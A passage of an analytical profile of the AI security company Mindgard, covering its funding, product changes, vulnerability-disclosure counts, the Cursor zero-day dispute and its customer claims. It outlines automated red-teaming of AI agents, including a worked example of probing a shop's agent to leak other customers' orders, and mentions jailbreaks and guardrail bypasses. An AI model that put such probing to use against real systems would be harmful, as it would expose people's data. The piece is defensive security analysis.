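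Geordie reached that point much faster than Mindgard. Its founders started it in early 2025, and by May 2026 it had raised a total of $36.5 million and had 37 employees. Mindgard took more than four years to raise its $42 million, and probably had fewer staff that spring. Timing presumably explains some of the difference. Mindgard was trying to sell AI security in 2023, when many companies had barely begun to use generative AI, whereas Geordie arrived after they had started to deploy agents. Geordie's founders had also come straight from management jobs at security companies, while Mindgard's first two founders came from a university.

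Using filings at Companies House, Kahn puts Geordie's valuation at about $180 million after the investment. Mindgard has not announced its valuation. Its round was the same size as Geordie's, but its valuation could be different because the investors may have bought very different proportions of each company.

Geordie's co-founder and chief technology officer, Benji Weber, is the engineer Mindgard hired from Snyk in February 2024. He was starting Geordie about a year later.

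## How Mindgard's product and description of itself changed

Mindgard has described its product in at least six ways since January 2023. Some descriptions came with new software, while others were mostly new names for what the company already sold.

### From a 60-second assessment to DAST-AI

The first version of Mindgard's product was for businesses that used AI but had nobody qualified to check it. The Lancaster team offered consultancy and a program that, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, did six to nine months of specialists' work in 60 seconds. The program ran "thousands" of attack scenarios and produced a report without jargon. Elsewhere the same article gives the time as "just minutes", so the 60 seconds may have been the time for one automated run, which covers only part of the specialists' work.

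By the seed round in September 2023, the product had grown to include defence. Lancaster University described a platform for threat analysis, detection and response, which would test a company's models, detect attacks on them and help to stop those attacks. Garraghan said the funding would bring it to ordinary enterprises as well as the intelligence organisations already using it. Outsiders can't check whether intelligence organisations were using it, because they seldom discuss their suppliers, but Mindgard was still tiny, which suggests trials or small installations.

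Mindgard's offer was at its broadest in about early 2024, when Garraghan told Maddyness that the company provided a "full-stack solution" of automated penetration testing, threat detection, response and data loss prevention (software that stops confidential information from leaving an organisation). That was a lot for such a small company to offer, and data loss prevention does not appear in its later announcements. Garraghan also said that buyers had treated AI security as an intriguing precaution a year earlier, but now wanted help at once because their projects were about to go live.

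The December 2024 version was much narrower. Mindgard (2024) called itself "the leader in Artificial Intelligence Security Testing" and its product DAST-AI, or Dynamic Application Security Testing for AI. Security teams already knew the term "dynamic application security testing", which means attacking a program from outside while it runs. Static testing means reading its code for mistakes. Dynamic testing suits AI because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and most of its weaknesses aren't visible in the code around it. Mindgard sold DAST-AI to security teams, developers and professional testers as an addition to the automated checks they already ran on new software.

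Lancaster University's case study from about the same time describes the product as having "hundreds" of attack scenarios, down from thousands in 2023, but also calls its attack library the world's largest. The team may have changed how it counted.

### Defence returns, and agents arrive

Mindgard widened its offer again in October 2025, when James Brear became chief executive. It now promised to find shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without the security team's knowledge, to automate red teaming, and to provide runtime protection, which detects and blocks attacks on a system while it is in use. In the announcement, Mindgard said its customers were in finance, healthcare and technology. It also newly emphasized offensive security, the practice of breaking into systems to show how it can be done.

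Runtime protection was new compared with DAST-AI, but it closely resembles Mindgard's 2023 detection and response. Mindgard started with testing, added defence, dropped defence from its main description and then brought it back.

In March 2026 Mindgard added automated reconnaissance, which it called the industry's first for AI models, agents and applications. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, as well as answer questions. The company now groups its software under the headings Discover, Assess and Defend. Mindgard's *Attack-Led. Evidence-Backed. Enterprise Ready* describes the software as an "autonomous red teamer" that covers models, agents, the tools connected to them and the servers that make those connections. The software's reports are meant for auditors and compliance staff as well as engineers.

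Mindgard now promises a smaller time saving. Its *Attack-Led Security for AI Systems & Agents* offers to cut risk assessment "from weeks to hours", rather than from six months to a minute. The new claim is far more believable, and a system with many connected tools takes longer to test than a single model.

### Reconnaissance, planning and attack

Mindgard's statement of its philosophy divides an attack into three phases: Recon, Plan and Attack. The target could be, for example, an online shop's customer-service agent that can look up orders in a database and issue refunds.

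During reconnaissance, the software identifies what the agent is, which systems it can reach (here an order database and a refund tool), and what instructions and filters the shop has set up. In planning, it determines which failures would harm this shop. The agent should show customers only their own orders, but the database may let it read everyone's, so the software prioritizes tests of that boundary over, for example, tests of whether the agent can be rude. It then runs the tests, ideally on a copy of the system filled with invented customers. If the agent reveals another customer's record, the shop has proof of a weakness and a list of the steps that led to it.

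Engineers can then restrict what the agent can read in the database, which is more reliable than instructing it not to reveal sensitive data, and rerun the tests. In the meantime, the Defend part of the platform can add a filter, though Mindgard warns that filters do not prove a system is secure.

The example also shows why the company now prefers to test whole systems. The same language model would be harmless in a shop where the agent could see only one customer's orders, but a test of the model alone would produce the same result for both shops.

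### What drove the changes

Between 2023 and 2026, Mindgard expanded its tests from individual models to systems of models, data and tools. It also reintroduced defence alongside testing, and the expertise it advertised shifted from PhD research towards professional hacking. Throughout, it has kept its automation, its attack library and its connection with Lancaster, which it still mentions in nearly every announcement.

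The spread of language models and agents best explains the first change. The group's 2022 research dealt with image classifiers, which only return a label. Once businesses connected models to their databases and email, an attacker could gain much more by misusing those connections than by copying the model. Garraghan's account to Maddyness suggests that buyers' interest grew at the same time. A 2025 survey by 451 Research, which Mindgard quoted, found that four in five enterprises had adopted security for generative AI or planned to.

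New staff probably explain the change in vocabulary. Aaron Portnoy and Rich Smith, who had built careers in offensive security, joined in 2025, and Mindgard made the phrase "offensive security" central to its marketing that autumn. In its timeline, the company now describes the 2024 funding round as an endorsement of "an offensive-security approach", although those words did not appear in the round's announcement.

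The investors' influence is harder to judge because most of the evidence is press releases, which companies issue when they raise money or hire someone. New descriptions of Mindgard appeared with the funding of 2023 and 2024 and with the new chief executive in 2025. This might mean that investors wanted a bigger market, but press releases would show the same timing even if investors had no influence.

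### What 175 disclosures measure

Mindgard's main evidence that its methods work is the number of vulnerabilities it has reported in well-known AI products. In March 2026 it claimed to have reported more than 80 in the previous 90 days. In August it claimed a total of more than 150, all "high-impact" and publicly disclosed, and by November the total on its website was more than 175.

Mindgard's *Disclosures*, an undated tracker, gives a breakdown from a time when the total was 156.

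| | Number | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to vendors | 156 | 100% |
| Accepted as valid by vendors | 132 | 85% |
| Fixed, with the vendor's confirmation | 98 | 63% |

The reports covered 38 products from 24 vendors. Vendors accepted 85% of the reports, which is good evidence that Mindgard is reporting real flaws, since vendors have little reason to admit to flaws they don't have. Vendors may not yet have examined some of the remaining 24 reports.

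The phrase "publicly disclosed" is more doubtful. The tracker's 156 records mix published findings with ones still being discussed privately, and the first 15 entries are all marked "Upcoming", with a title but no details. If the August figure came from this list, it included vulnerabilities that the public could not yet read about. The tracker also has no severity ratings to support "high-impact".

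Those 15 entries concern software from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Anyscale and the Joblib project that developers use to run or store AI models. The flaws are memory errors, missing identity checks and mistakes in handling files or web traffic, and none involves talking a model into misbehaving. They are real security problems, but people in Portnoy's profession were finding similar ones long before chatbots, and they are little evidence of whether the platform can find weaknesses in how AI behaves. The total also doesn't show how many flaws the platform found by itself and how many a researcher found by hand.

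Other organisations publish more detail. Anthropic, the AI developer, keeps a dashboard of the flaws it reports in other people's software, with separate counts for flaws acknowledged by maintainers, patched, and entered in a public catalogue. A large total is also becoming less impressive as AI makes flaws easier to find. A July 2026 article listed in *Artificial Intelligence*, from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, argues that disclosures are rising sharply without a matching rise in risk.

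### The Cursor dispute

Mindgard's most contentious disclosure concerned Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that SpaceX bought for $60 billion in June 2026. On Windows, opening a project that an attacker had prepared could run the attacker's program without any warning. Portnoy made the flaw public on 14 July in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, seven months after Mindgard reported it privately.

| Date | Event |
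|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and reports it to Cursor's security address |
| Following weeks | Mindgard appeals publicly for a contact. Cursor's security chief blames a failed automation and invites it to resubmit through HackerOne, which runs Cursor's bug bounty programme |
| Early 2026 | The programme rejects the report as out of scope. HackerOne then reopens it and reproduces the flaw |
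| February to April 2026 | Cursor does not answer requests for updates |
| 14 July 2026 | Mindgard publishes |
| 17 July 2026 | The flaw receives an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities |
| August 2026 | Cursor announces a fix and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later |

The account of events before publication comes mostly from Mindgard, though Cursor has admitted that it failed to follow up. VulnCheck, an outside security company, credits Mindgard with the discovery in its catalogue entry, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE* (2026), and rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, or "high".

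Cursor's replies changed from week to week. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, written the day after publication, quotes a spokesperson as saying "we are addressing this". Soon afterwards the company told the press that the flaw was outside its bounty programme, as The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* reported. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor argues that customers choose which projects to open and so share responsibility for what is in them. The danger was limited to Windows users who opened a folder that already contained a malicious program, and customers working with untrusted code could turn on Workspace Trust, a protective setting.

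Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that developers constantly open unfamiliar projects to inspect them, and reasonably expect that looking at code will not run it. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people had bought Cursor for. Makers of several similar tools had accepted responsibility for fixing the same kind of flaw. Mindgard also argued that the scope of a bounty programme determines who gets paid but does not affect whether customers are safe.

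Mindgard has the stronger argument, and the best evidence is Cursor's own fix. The August update changed the editor's behavior for everyone, including customers who never touched the setting. Cursor can evidently reject a report and still fix the flaw. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a different flaw that the company fixed in three days before closing the report as merely "informative".

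It is less clear whether Cursor was still vulnerable when Mindgard published. Mindgard wrote that the latest version it had tested was vulnerable. But Ofonagoro (2026) reported a silent fix shortly before publication in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, and a customer on Cursor's forum cited press reports that dated the fix to 13 July. These accounts could both be true if Mindgard's last test was a little old, and its article has an "updated" date of 17 June. But "we are addressing this" would be an odd way to describe a flaw fixed two days earlier.

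Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers as well as users, and Mindgard's article had enough detail for a reader to reproduce the problem. But Mindgard had waited 211 days before publishing it. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline of 90 days in one paragraph and 30 in another, and the *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, another AI security company, allows 60. Cursor had ample time by any of these standards. Mindgard could have issued a vaguer warning, but the flaw was so simple that any advice precise enough to protect users would have revealed most of it.

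In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, the forum post that cited the July date, a customer wrote that their security team had suspended use of Cursor and could find no official statement that would let it resume.

Mindgard stresses that the attack needed no prompt injection or manipulation of a model. The case therefore shows that Mindgard's researchers were skilled and persisted with a slow vendor, but it is weak evidence that AI needs an entirely new kind of security testing.

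### Who the customers are

Mindgard's claims about its customers have grown, though not steadily.

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | James Brear | "battle-tested in Fortune 500 companies" |
| March 2026 | Mindgard | Fortune 500 security teams already use the platform |
| August 2026 | Mindgard | In use at "a large number of the Fortune 2000" |
| August 2026 | Lancaster University | In use at "a number of globally-leading companies" |
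| November 2026 | Mindgard's timeline | "Secured Fortune 500 design partners" during 2026 |

A design partner is an early customer that helps a supplier shape its product, often for a reduced price or none. "Battle-tested" implies more than this, and the timeline dates the relationship to the year after Brear's remark. The claims could all be accurate if a few very large companies are design partners and a larger number of smaller ones are ordinary customers.

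"Fortune 2000" is a loose term. Fortune's best-known list has 500 American companies, while the Global 2000 is published by Forbes. "A large number" of 2,000 could mean 20 or 500, and the lower end is much more likely for a company of Mindgard's size. Kristjan Laanemaa of Karma Ventures, which had just invested, said only that "some of the most demanding" of these companies rely on the product. The security chief of Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, has praised Mindgard for reporting flaws in Zed's software, but not for its platform.

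### The "psycho-technical attack surface"

In August 2026 Mindgard said it had the first platform to exploit the "newly discovered psycho-technical attack surface" of AI. An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can try to get into a system. Mindgard did not define the full phrase, but "psycho-technical" presumably means a combination of persuasion and ordinary hacking. In its philosophy statement, the company describes combining security research with behavioural science, and argues that attackers can misuse the tools connected to a model by exploiting how the model responds to language.

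If so, it fairly describes a real problem, but "newly discovered" goes too far. Prompt injection and jailbreaks both work through language, and Mindgard was already selling tests for them in 2024. Lancaster University repeated the phrase almost word for word when it announced the funding. Bacudo (2026), in *Mindgard raises USD $30 million to boost AI security*, reported most of the company's other claims but not this one. Nobody independent of Mindgard and its university seems to have adopted the term.

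Mindgard's statements about what counts as a serious finding are also in some tension. In its philosophy statement, the company complains that many red teams concentrate on content and safety problems with little relevance to security, creating "operational noise". But in the August announcement, it includes failures of ChatGPT's image-generation guardrails among its three leading examples of high-impact vulnerabilities.

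Mindgard would probably reply that it objects only to indiscriminate content testing. A bank gains little from learning that its chatbot can be made to swear, but OpenAI offers image generation to the public, and forbidden images are a serious failure of that product. A guardrail is also a security control, and a method that defeats it for images might defeat it elsewhere. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. The same statement defines the risks that matter as those affecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and an offensive picture does not fit easily under any of these. The platform also sells safety evaluations alongside security ones, so in practice Mindgard takes a broader view of risk than the one in its stated philosophy.

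### Rivals

Mindgard makes its "first" and "leader" claims in a crowded market. HiddenLayer also researches and publishes vulnerabilities in other companies' products. Geordie AI, Benji Weber's company, instead starts with the agents a business already runs. Mindgard and Geordie AI overlap more now that Mindgard offers discovery and runtime protection.

Larger security firms have bought several of the specialists and can sell AI testing to their existing customers. Mindgard remains independent and has to persuade those customers to take on another supplier. In its current pitch, Mindgard emphasizes its researchers and the private collection of attack techniques they add to with each disclosure. These are the things a large firm would find hardest to copy quickly.
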